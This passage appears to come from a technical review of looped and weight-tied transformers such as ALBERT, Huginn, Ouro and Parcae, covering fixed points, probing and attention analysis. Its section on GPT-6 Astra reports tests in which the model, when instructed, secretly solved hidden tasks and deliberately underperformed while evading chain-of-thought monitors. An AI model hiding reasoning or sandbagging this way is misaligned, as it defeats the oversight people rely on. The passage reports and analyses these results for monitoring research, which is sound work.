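Here F combines the attention heads' value and output matrices. Suppose a vector has two equal components, and F doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. After five steps the first is 32 times as large as the second, and the vector soon points almost entirely in the first component's direction. In the attention-only ALBERT, all the tokens turn towards the same direction and become nearly identical. In some ALBERT variants, however, F's leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, and the tokens keep rotating in a plane instead of settling on one direction.

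ALBERT-large belongs to the first group. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated runs with ten tokens each. The tokens quickly drew together but had not fully aligned with the dominant direction after 24 layers.

The complete model behaves differently. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the output layer to models' intermediate states, much like the logit lens, on sentences with no masked words. From most layers of ALBERT, the output layer recovered more than 80% of the input tokens. That would be impossible if every position held the same vector, so something keeps the tokens distinct. The MLP is the most likely candidate, since it is the largest part that the attention-only analysis omits.

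Kao and colleagues also ran the shared layer more times than in training. After 50 applications, about 80% of the input tokens could still be recovered from ALBERT-large's states, but not from ALBERT-xxlarge's. A layer could pass this test by preserving its input, so the result is not evidence that the extra applications improved an answer. BERT-base, which has separate weights for each layer, also passed, even with some layers duplicated.

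### Solving for the fixed point directly

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, made the fixed point itself the output of the network. They had observed that the states of weight-tied networks tend to approach a fixed point as depth increases. Instead of running a chosen number of layers, a deep equilibrium model looks for a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

where f is the shared layer and x is the input, which enters at every step. This is the same as finding where f(z, x) − z equals zero. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates how the difference changes with z and uses that estimate to choose the next guess.

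Solving the equation f(z) = z can find a fixed point even when repeating the layer doesn't converge. For example, if f(z) = 8 − z, repetition from 0 gives 8, 0, 8, 0 and so on, with steps that never shrink, but solving 8 − z = z gives the fixed point 4. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this in weight-tied transformers, where stacking layers tended to make the state oscillate around a fixed point that Broyden's method reached steadily. ALBERT's persistent steps therefore don't rule out a nearby fixed point. But nothing in ALBERT's training favours one, because the loss depends only on the state after a set number of layers.

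The state is certain to settle under repeated applications of f if f is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different states closer together by at least some fixed factor. In that case, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes, the starting state doesn't affect where it settles.

To train the model, Bai and colleagues needed to know how z* moves when a weight θ changes. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

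dz*/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

with everything evaluated at z*. The last factor is the direct effect of the weight on one application of f. The inverse accounts for that effect feeding back through the state. The formula needs only the final state, so training doesn't have to store the states along the way, and memory use fell by up to 88%.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Bai and colleagues compared small models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. An ordinary four-layer transformer scored 35.8, a weight-tied one with 16 layers scored 34.9, and an equilibrium model scored 32.4, all with 4.5 to 4.9 million parameters outside the embeddings. At a larger size, the equilibrium model only matched a 16-layer transformer with separate weights (24.2 against 24.3). Equilibrium models also took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer. Reaching the exact fixed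 point isn't always worth the extra computation. On image tasks, *Revisiting Implicit Models*, a 2023 comparison, found that plain weight-tied networks could be more accurate than equilibrium models while using less computation.

An equilibrium model has no sequence of layer roles to explain. The intermediate guesses depend on the solver, and a different solver could reach the same fixed point z* through different guesses. This leaves only a single application of f, at z*, to explain.

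A single application of the shared layer may still contain many different operations. Bai and colleagues proved that a weight-tied network with input injection can reproduce any ordinary layered network of the same depth, provided its state is wide enough. Their construction gives each original layer its own slot in the state. The shared layer contains all the original weight matrices, and each matrix reads the previous layer's slot and writes to its own layer's slot. The example below applies this construction to the input 4 with three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3. Every step updates all three slots at once.

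| | Slot A = input + 1 | Slot B = 2 × A | Slot C = B − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Step 2 | 5 | 10 | −3 |
| Step 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Step 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The correct answer, 7, appears at step 3, and further steps change nothing, so the network has reached a fixed point through a step-by-step computation. In this construction, extra width can make up for shared weights, but a network with 24 equally wide layers would need a state 24 times as wide. ALBERT-large is no wider than BERT-large, so the proof doesn't imply that it could copy BERT-large's layers.

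### Probing ALBERT layer by layer

Earlier work on BERT suggested that layers at different depths specialise in different linguistic tasks. Probes tend to find parts of speech first, then names, and then grammatical structure and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that an order of this kind holds on average but not always for individual sentences. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) describes a similar order in BERTje, a Dutch model, with the information for each task spread over many layers. ALBERT is a useful comparison because all its layers share the same weights, so any such order could not come from layer-specific weights.

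In *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models*, Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues (2020) tested whether probes could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with relative clauses, such as "a woman who sought" and "a woman which sought". They used about 48,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on every layer of ALBERT-base, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT. Probe performance was almost identical across the three models from layer 1 to layer 5. After layer 5, it kept improving for BERT and RoBERTa but stayed roughly flat for ALBERT.

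| Model | Accuracy before the first layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 79.7% | 84.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.1% | 85.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 72.1% | 83.0% |

These probes partly relied on a shortcut. In the training sentences, "who" appeared mostly in grammatical examples. When the researchers replaced "which" with "who" to make a sentence ungrammatical, the probes detected the error at most half the time.

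In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues probed the same three models for swapped words, swapped clauses and a word that doesn't fit the sentence. ALBERT was clearly worse than the other two at detecting the misfit word, and they attribute this to weight sharing. They then fine-tuned the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and probed them again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the lower and upper layers.

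| Probe | BERT, layers 0–6 | BERT, layers 7–12 | ALBERT, layers 0–6 | ALBERT, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | −0.37 | −3.24 | −0.70 | −2.73 |
| Swapped clauses | −0.48 | −0.85 | −0.35 | −1.53 |
| Misfit word | −0.30 | −1.09 | −0.60 | −2.82 |

Fine-tuning has larger effects near the top of both BERT and ALBERT, even though ALBERT uses one set of weights for every layer and fine-tuning changes all its layers at once. A small change to the shared weights can build up each time the layer runs. Larger effects near the top therefore don't require the upper layers to have specialised weights, although BERT alone might suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes those layers.

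Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained their own ALBERT-base and probed it throughout training for parts of speech, phrase types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Layers near the output did worse than those near the input early in training, later overtook them, and then declined somewhat. They also followed a single attention head, number 11, in layers 1, 2 and 8. A diagonal attention pattern appeared first in layer 8, then in layer 2 and last in layer 1. The head has the same weights in all three layers, so at some points in training it produced different patterns at different depths. This is more direct evidence than the probe scores that the layers play different roles, because it concerns what the head does with its input.

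Few studies directly compare ALBERT and BERT layer by layer, and none of them tests whether ALBERT follows BERT's order, in which parts of speech are resolved in earlier layers than coreference. If it does, layer-specific weights cannot be the only cause of that order, since ALBERT has none. The order could instead come from the tasks themselves. A word's part of speech is often clear from the word and its neighbours, but coreference may take several rounds of attention to gather the relevant context, whether or not those rounds use the same weights.

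The matching grammaticality results in layers 1 to 5 suggest that the early rise doesn't depend on separate weights for each layer. BERT's further gains above layer 5 might depend on them, or on BERT having nine times as many parameters.

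## The search for intermediate steps in Huginn

Lan and colleagues measured only how far ALBERT's state moved at each layer. Geiping and colleagues plotted the path the state took in Huginn, the looped language model with a four-layer core. They ran the core for 128 loops, treated the last state as an approximate end point s*, and measured the distance ‖sᵢ − s*‖ after each loop i for every token in a passage. Unlike a deep equilibrium model, Huginn does not have to reach a fixed point, so if its states settle, that behavior is learned.

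### Settling, orbiting and drifting

The states for many tokens settled, though at different speeds. In one example, a user asked Huginn an unsafe question, and the states for the question's key words settled especially slowly. The states for three identical dot tokens in a row also behaved differently from one another. Training used the same number of loops for every token in a sequence, so it never directly taught the model to spend longer on some tokens than on others.

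For the token "school", the distance to s* rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily. A circling state would produce this pattern because s* would be one point on the circle, which the state would repeatedly approach and leave. Geiping and colleagues examined the paths more closely with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. They plotted the paths of selected tokens along the first six directions, in three pairs.

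Some paths settled at a single point. The path for the "3" in a maths question about a 3-egg omelette circled in all three planes, and similar orbits often appeared for words such as "makes" and "thinks". The path for "wrong", from the unsafe question, drifted in a single direction, which the paper calls a slider.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might serve a purpose similar to the periodic patterns in some transformers trained on arithmetic. Such a model can store a number as an angle and add by rotating it, much as adding hours turns the hand of a clock. The comparison is loose because the angle in such a model represents the number, but Huginn's state for "3" keeps turning while the number stays the same. The orbits also appear on many words unrelated to arithmetic.

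They suggest that a slider could count loops. If each loop adds roughly the same vector d, then sᵢ ≈ s₀ + i·d, and the state's component along d indicates how many loops have run. Huginn's core does not receive the loop number, so this drift could supply it. Like the label in the switching rule, the drift could let the same weights do one job in early loops and another in later ones. The count would eventually stop increasing, because Huginn rescales the state at the end of every loop, which limits how far the state can move in any direction.

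The patterns seem real, since they reappeared when Geiping and colleagues started the core from different random states, but their function is a guess. The plots cover a few selected tokens and six directions of a state with 5,280 numbers, so they can't show how common each pattern is. Geiping and colleagues also didn't intervene on the patterns. They could test the counting idea by pushing the state for "wrong" back along its drift and checking whether the next loops behave like earlier ones. An orbit might have no effect on the output if it lies in directions that the coda ignores.

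Geiping and colleagues also tracked the output, using a rule that stops looping on a token once two successive loops give almost the same prediction. Stopping early barely changed Huginn's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (5.56 against 5.63). Questions about moral scenarios needed about 3.5 more loops per token than high-school mathematics, though one might expect mathematics to need more if each loop were one step of reasoning. However, an average over tokens is a poor measure of how many loops the hard tokens need, because a written maths answer contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

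### Two lenses on the same state

A trajectory shows how the state moves but not what information it holds. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to decode that information to find out whether Huginn works through a problem in its hidden states, as other models do in a written chain of thought.

The main test used 2,000 questions that each apply two operations to three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. A system message and four examples instructed the model to give only the answer. With 16 loops, Huginn answered 19% correctly.

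Lu and colleagues decoded each state s at the last token position in two ways. The logit lens uses only the output matrix W, while the coda lens first runs the state through C, the two layers of Huginn's coda:

logit lens: RMSNorm(s) W

coda lens: RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(s))) W

Here, RMSNorm is the normalisation step. A loop ends after the fourth core layer, and the coda lens applied at that point gives essentially the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there.

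The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. The table lists each lens's top five tokens, including word fragments, for one question in the sixteenth loop.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Core layer 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Core layer 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Core layer 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
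| Core layer 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens at core layer 4 could begin a whole number, but almost none of the logit lens's could. At layers 1 and 2, the logit lens gave many numbers and the coda lens virtually none. Under either lens, the rank of the final prediction jumped up and down once per loop, rather than improving fairly steadily as in GPT-2. With only the logit lens at every layer, the prediction would seem to disappear at the end of each loop and return at the start of the next.

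Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 differs because its output goes to both the coda and the first layer of the next loop. Training probably also explains much of the disagreement. The coda receives only layer 4's states during training, so it isn't trained to decode states from layers 1 and 2. The output matrix normally comes after the coda, so it isn't trained to decode layer 4's states directly.

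The digits that the logit lens finds at layers 1 to 3 are harder to explain. Huginn uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the lens may partly be detecting digits that attention has copied from the question. A digit on its list may therefore not be a candidate answer.

Comparing the same layer across loops avoids the jumps. After the first loop, the coda lens at layer 4 gave the same five tokens for three different questions: a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". By loop 8 it gave only digits, which differed between the questions. For the question in the table, the first digit listed was 5 after loop 8 and 6 after loop 16. Huginn seems to determine the type of answer before the particular digit, which is compatible with both refinement and step-by-step computation.

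### Looking for a 6 before a 7

Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn's loops. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn multiplies in earlier loops and adds in later ones, 6 should rise in the ranking of candidate tokens before 7 does.

The experiment used only the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. It used the logit lens to read the states at layer 3 and the coda lens to read those at layer 4, since these combinations gave the most sensible readouts.

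The predicted order did not appear. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, and on average the final answer ranked above the intermediate result. In most examples, however, the two swapped order around loop 6. Lu and colleagues say this might mean that the model re-evaluates the answer in light of the intermediate result, but did not investigate further.

The rise of the intermediate digit is weak evidence that Huginn calculated it. Lu and colleagues compared it with the word "the", but all four examples in this prompt had one-digit answers, so almost any digit should outrank "the". A digit that plays no part in the calculation, such as 8, would be a better control. If 6 rose no faster than 8, its rise would not be evidence that Huginn calculated 2 × 3. Some of the 67 correct answers may also be lucky guesses, because a model that picks a digit at random is right one time in ten.

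The absence of the expected order in the logit lens results is also weak evidence that Huginn skipped the intermediate step. For example, a model's state could have a slot A for working and a slot B for the answer, with an output layer that reads only slot B. The first loop writes 6 in slot A, and the second adds 1 and writes 7 in slot B. The lens never shows the 6, but changing slot A to 4 after the first loop would change the answer to 5. In a real model, the logit lens scores the token "6" by taking the dot product of the normalised state with that token's output vector, w₆. If the model stores its intermediate result in a direction at right angles to w₆, the score does not change, but the next loop's matrices can still read the result.

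The 6 could also be at another token position. When the question puts 2 × 3 in brackets, the closing bracket comes after everything needed to work out the product. Huginn could compute 6 there and move it to the last position through attention, but Lu and colleagues decoded only the last position. The model could also do both operations within one loop, since the core has four layers. Readings taken once per loop would then show both digits rising together, which is roughly what Lu and colleagues saw.

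The experiment is evidence against the idea that the state at the last position passes through the words of a written solution one after another. Lu and colleagues say that hidden steps may be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect, and they propose activation patching as a follow-up. Later studies with other readouts found answers in Huginn's states that the model had not written out.

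### More loops or more writing

Lu and colleagues also tested whether extra loops could replace written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They again told Huginn to answer immediately, this time after showing it eight examples.

| Loops | Written reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 3.11% |
| 8 | No | 4.47% |
| 16 | No | 4.78% |
| 32 | No | 4.93% |
| 64 | No | 4.70% |
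| 128 | No | 4.93% |
| 256 | No | 4.62% |
| 64 | Yes | 24.87% strict, 38.13% flexible |

Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while flexible scoring accepts other formats. On the test's 1,319 questions, going from 4 to 32 loops added 24 correct answers, and further loops added none.

Written reasoning gives the model much more computation as well as somewhere to store intermediate results. At 64 loops, each token passes through 260 virtual layers, so 100 tokens of written reasoning use 26,000 layer applications. A one-token answer at 256 loops uses 1,028. Huginn's training data was also weighted heavily towards code and mathematical reasoning, so it probably contained many more written solutions than bare answers.

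Even so, Huginn's low accuracy in the table limits what anyone could have found in its states. It answers only 5% of word problems and 19% of two-step sums without writing anything down, so it rarely completes several steps internally, whatever its architecture would allow. Researchers may therefore have failed to find a hidden chain of thought because the model can do little multi-step arithmetic without writing it out. Looped models that solve such problems reliably are a better place to look for intermediate steps.

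### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, hidden reasoning in looped models became a public controversy. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved the model would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique was recurrent depth, according to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

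Developers read models' chains of thought to catch deception and other misbehaviour. If a model can do more computation between tokens, it needs to write down less of its reasoning. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

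OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the result of the one before. Repeated layers count each time they run, so the limit applies whether or not Astra loops. This limit would rule out running a stack of ordinary size for anything like Huginn's 32 loops. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

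This reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Raschka notes that the same remark would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn states as fact that Astra loops its layers, and writes that OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, said the company had limited the use of looping. In the posted statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki mentions only depth.

OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model read each model's chain of thought to detect particular behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task. This monitoring model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but it remained in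 two of the test settings.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths problems with no written reasoning and estimated its time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, Pachocki's figure is only partly reassuring, because a limit on depth restricts how many operations a model can perform in sequence, but a better-trained model can still achieve more with the same number.

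There do seem to be limits to what Astra can hide. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve maths problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on a coding task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this. Astra was much better at evading detection on shorter tasks. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide this, a monitor with access only to the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

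None of these tests compares a looped Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop, so they can't show that looping caused the decline. Raschka points out that more capable models often need fewer tokens anyway. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people would call Sol less interpretable for that reason. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to answer without writing out its reasoning, which looping would most plausibly cause.

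In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors, reported that "some architectural changes" and base models that predict text better both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This supports the general concern about architecture, but the study's summary mentions neither recurrent depth nor Astra, so it does not settle whether Astra loops its layers.

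Pachocki mentioned activation monitoring to reporters as one remedy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This method examines a model's internal states instead of its text. Developers who monitor a looped model this way would face the problem that Lu and colleagues met at Huginn's fourth core layer, where one readout gave digits and another gave "friendships" for the same state. They would have to check each readout separately at every layer where they use it.

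## Four looped language models compared with ordinary ones

Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's states and found that the readouts changed from one core layer to the next, and that much of this pattern repeated in every loop. Blayney and colleagues looked for similar repetition in four looped language models and compared the layers inside a loop with those of ordinary models.

The four looped models are Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a converted Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and Parcae 770M. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes how the Llama model was converted from an ordinary transformer by turning its middle layers into a loop. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) introduced the family that includes Parcae 770M in *Parcae*, and designed it to keep training stable.

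| Model | Prelude, core and coda layers | Loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | about 32 on average | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | about 32 on average | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | about 8 on average | Yes |

Most measurements use 256 maths problems from GSM8K. Blayney and colleagues gave the models each problem with its worked solution, so the results show how the models process a solution, not whether they could find one.

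### A separate fixed point for each layer

If a complete loop leaves some state unchanged, the state after each layer inside the loop also repeats on every pass. Suppose the loop applies layers B₁, B₂ and B₃ in turn and takes the state x back to x. Let y = B₁(x) be the state after the first layer. Layers B₂ and B₃ take y back to x, and B₁ then takes x to y again. So y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at B₂, and the same argument works for any other starting layer.

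In the example below, layer A halves the state and layer B adds 3.

| | Start | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer A | – | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.625 | 3 |
| After layer B | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 | 6 |

The state ends up moving between 3 and 6 forever. Each layer then receives the same input in every loop and makes the same change to it. A cycle like this would produce readouts that differ between layers but repeat from loop to loop, as Huginn's did.

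Attention patterns must settle too, because a head computes its pattern from the state using matrices that stay the same. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound on how much a layer's pattern can change between two loops:

change in attention pattern ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in the layer's input

Here B is the input's maximum size, κ measures the size of the head's combined query and key matrices, and d is the head's width. If the input stops changing, so does the attention pattern, but the pattern can also stay fixed while the input moves in directions that don't affect it.

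### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps got smaller, but that doesn't guarantee convergence. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit. Ouro's training used only four loops, so most of this drift happened far outside that range.

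Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested eight looped models with a different criterion. They counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. In Huginn and Parcae, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. They ran Ouro for six loops, so its test compares the last of five steps with the first. Only 10% to 19% of tokens settled in Ouro 1.4B, but 93% to 96% settled in Ouro 2.6B. The drift that Blayney and colleagues found may therefore not occur in the larger Ouro, although shorter late steps don't prove that it has a fixed point.

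Blayney and colleagues also checked how often Huginn's states circle or drift, as Geiping and colleagues had seen for selected tokens. On GSM8K questions without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of tokens did either. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots. These rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the patterns were rare under every setting they tried. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which proposes models designed around fixed points, cites their work as showing that the vast majority of tokens in looped language models converge, but this does not hold for Ouro 1.4B.

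### Why the input has to keep entering

A one-number model shows what makes a loop settle. Let the state x follow

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + e

where e is the encoded input and ρ is the share of the old state that survives each loop. The table starts from x = 0 with e = 1.

| ρ | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |

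For any ρ between 0 and 1, the state approaches e/(1 − ρ), and each loop multiplies its distance from that limit by ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 2e, and at ρ = 1 the state grows without bound. The earlier example of iterative refinement, in which an estimate repeatedly halves its distance from 8, is this equation with ρ = 0.5 and e = 4.

If e enters only at the start, ρ = 0.5 shrinks the state to zero whatever the text was, so the state settles but retains no information about the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore requires a useful fixed point to attract nearby states and to vary with the input.

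In a real model the state is a vector h, and Prairie and colleagues write the loop as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e)

where A and B are matrices and R contains everything nonlinear that the attention and MLP steps contribute. Without R, the state settles if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Prairie and colleagues trained Huginn-style models without Huginn's normalisation of the stream and tracked this number. Runs that diverged had learned a radius of 1 or more, while runs that converged had stayed below 1.

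Parcae rules out the unstable values by making A diagonal, with entries of the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)). Since Δ is a positive step size, each entry lies between 0 and 1 whatever value of a the model learns. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried. The unconstrained design trained successfully only at the lowest rate, and normalising the stream, as Huginn does, allowed successful training at the lowest two.

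Blayney and colleagues measured the spectral radius of A in four trained models.

| Model | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

All four figures are well below 1, but they leave out R, so they don't establish whether a loop settles. A loop with A = 1 would still settle if its layers subtracted half the state on each pass, while one with A = 0.5 would grow without limit if its layers added the whole state, because each pass would multiply the state by 1.5. The figure for Huginn is even less informative, as Blayney and colleagues acknowledge, because Huginn normalises its stream and so doesn't follow the equation.

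They got more direct evidence about architecture from 12-layer networks with random weights. With input injection, the state settled under most arrangements of the normalisation steps, and without it no arrangement was stable. Ouro's arrangement was unstable either way, so adding input injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it settle. In one network without injection, the state grew so large that each new addition barely changed its direction, so the network seemed to converge when they compared only the direction of its states.

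### Attention stages inside one loop

To compare looped and ordinary models, Blayney and colleagues used a mixing score, which measures how widely a layer spreads its attention. For the token at position i, they take the entropy of its attention weights α and divide it by log i, the largest value possible when i tokens are visible:

score of token i = −Σ α log α / log i

The layer's score is the average over all heads and all tokens except the first token, which can attend only to itself. For one head and four tokens, the calculation might go as follows.

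| Token | Attention weights | Entropy | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | log 2 | log 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | log 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | log 2 | log 4 | 0.5 |

The head's mixing score is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if token 4 attended to tokens 3 and 4 instead of tokens 1 and 2, because the score does not depend on which tokens the head attends to.

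In an ordinary model, the score rises and falls with depth. In the looped models, this pattern repeats in every loop, and each physical layer's score soon approaches a constant across loops. Blayney and colleagues correlated each loop's profile with that of an ordinary model, counting the prelude and coda as part of every loop. They compared Parcae with a Parcae of the same size that they trained with one loop, and the other three models with Llama 3.2 1B.

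| Model | Average correlation with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | −0.24 |

The two highest figures are less impressive than they look, because most of each profile comes from layers outside the loop, which never repeat. These make up 8 of the 14 layers in retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 in Parcae. Retrofitted Llama also inherited its weights from the model used for comparison. Its core cycles through the middle stages of the original, while its prelude and coda handle the beginning and the end.

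Ouro's correlation of 0.47 is lower but harder to dismiss, because all 24 of its layers loop and it did not start as an ordinary Llama. In the first loop, the correlation was 0.64. A single loop of Ouro therefore goes through roughly the same changes in mixing as the full depth of an ordinary model, and the next loop repeats them.

Ouro 2.6B fits two such sequences into each loop. Its 48 layers began as two copies of the same 24, and each half still resembles a complete Llama. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) likewise found recurring patterns that line up with the duplicated block in models that grow by duplicating their middle layers during training. So copied layers can keep similar roles after their weights become free to differ.

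Deep supervision could explain why each of Ouro's loops resembles a complete model, since training rewards a good prediction at the end of every loop. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small models with four loops and a loss on the final output only, and repeating stages still appeared. These stages matched an ordinary model best without input injection. Adding input injection improved the match in the last loop but worsened it in the earlier ones.

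### Why Huginn is different

Huginn's mixing profile does not resemble that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues examined. It lacks the usual rise and fall, which is more informative than the correlation of −0.24, because a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance in a profile of only eight layers.

Blayney and colleagues attribute this to normalisation. Many ordinary models develop massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream. Attention heads in these models often put most of their weight on the first token, which limits how much information they mix. Huginn rescales its stream after every attention step and every MLP step, so massive activations can't build up.

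To test this, they zeroed the output of the MLP that produces retrofitted Llama's massive activations. The model's mixing profile then stopped resembling an ordinary model's. This supports their explanation, but removing an entire MLP near the start of a model also removes whatever else it computes. Training a version of Huginn without the extra normalisation would be a better test, though Prairie and colleagues' failed runs suggest that this version would also need something like Parcae's constraint on A.

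### What the states contain

Mixing scores describe only attention. Blayney and colleagues tested how useful the states were on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained a linear probe at every virtual layer to pick the right answer from the average state over all tokens. They also applied the logit lens and chose the answer whose words it scored highest.

Broadly, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end of the block. This is the order expected from Lad and colleagues' stages.

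Ouro has no coda, so the end of its stack has to produce a prediction in every loop. In later loops, its logit-lens accuracy starts high, falls in the early layers and then recovers. The early layers seem to turn a state that is ready for output back into one that the middle layers can use. The dip would then mean that the output layer temporarily can't decode the answer, not that the model has lost it. A plot with one point per loop would miss the dip.

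In Huginn, probe accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues describe this as iterative refinement of the model's concepts. This rise is some of the better evidence for improvement from loop to loop, but an average over many questions can't distinguish refinement from step-by-step computation. Huginn also starts from a random state, so some of the early gain may come from replacing noise with information about the text.

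Blayney and colleagues found no meaningful fall in the entropy of the decoded prediction from loop to loop in any of the four models. Entropy should fall if loops mainly make a model more certain of its next token.

### When the loop has only one layer

All four models have at least four layers in the loop, which leaves room for several stages, unlike a single repeated layer. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier that applies one transformer layer 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for a model with 12 separate layers and ten times as many parameters.

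The model's stages are spread across the loops. Its attention heads located the main object best around the middle of the run, then got worse at it. Classification accuracy was low until about the sixth step and kept rising after the heads had passed their peak. Byra and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate particular MLP neurons. For the same neurons, these images showed simple textures in early steps and more structured patterns in later ones.

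The shared weights evidently didn't confine this layer to one role. Whether a physical layer keeps a stable role may therefore depend on how many other layers are in the loop. With 24 layers, each stage can have its own weights and the model can repeat the sequence, but with one layer, only the changing state can distinguish the stages.

### Beyond the trained number of loops

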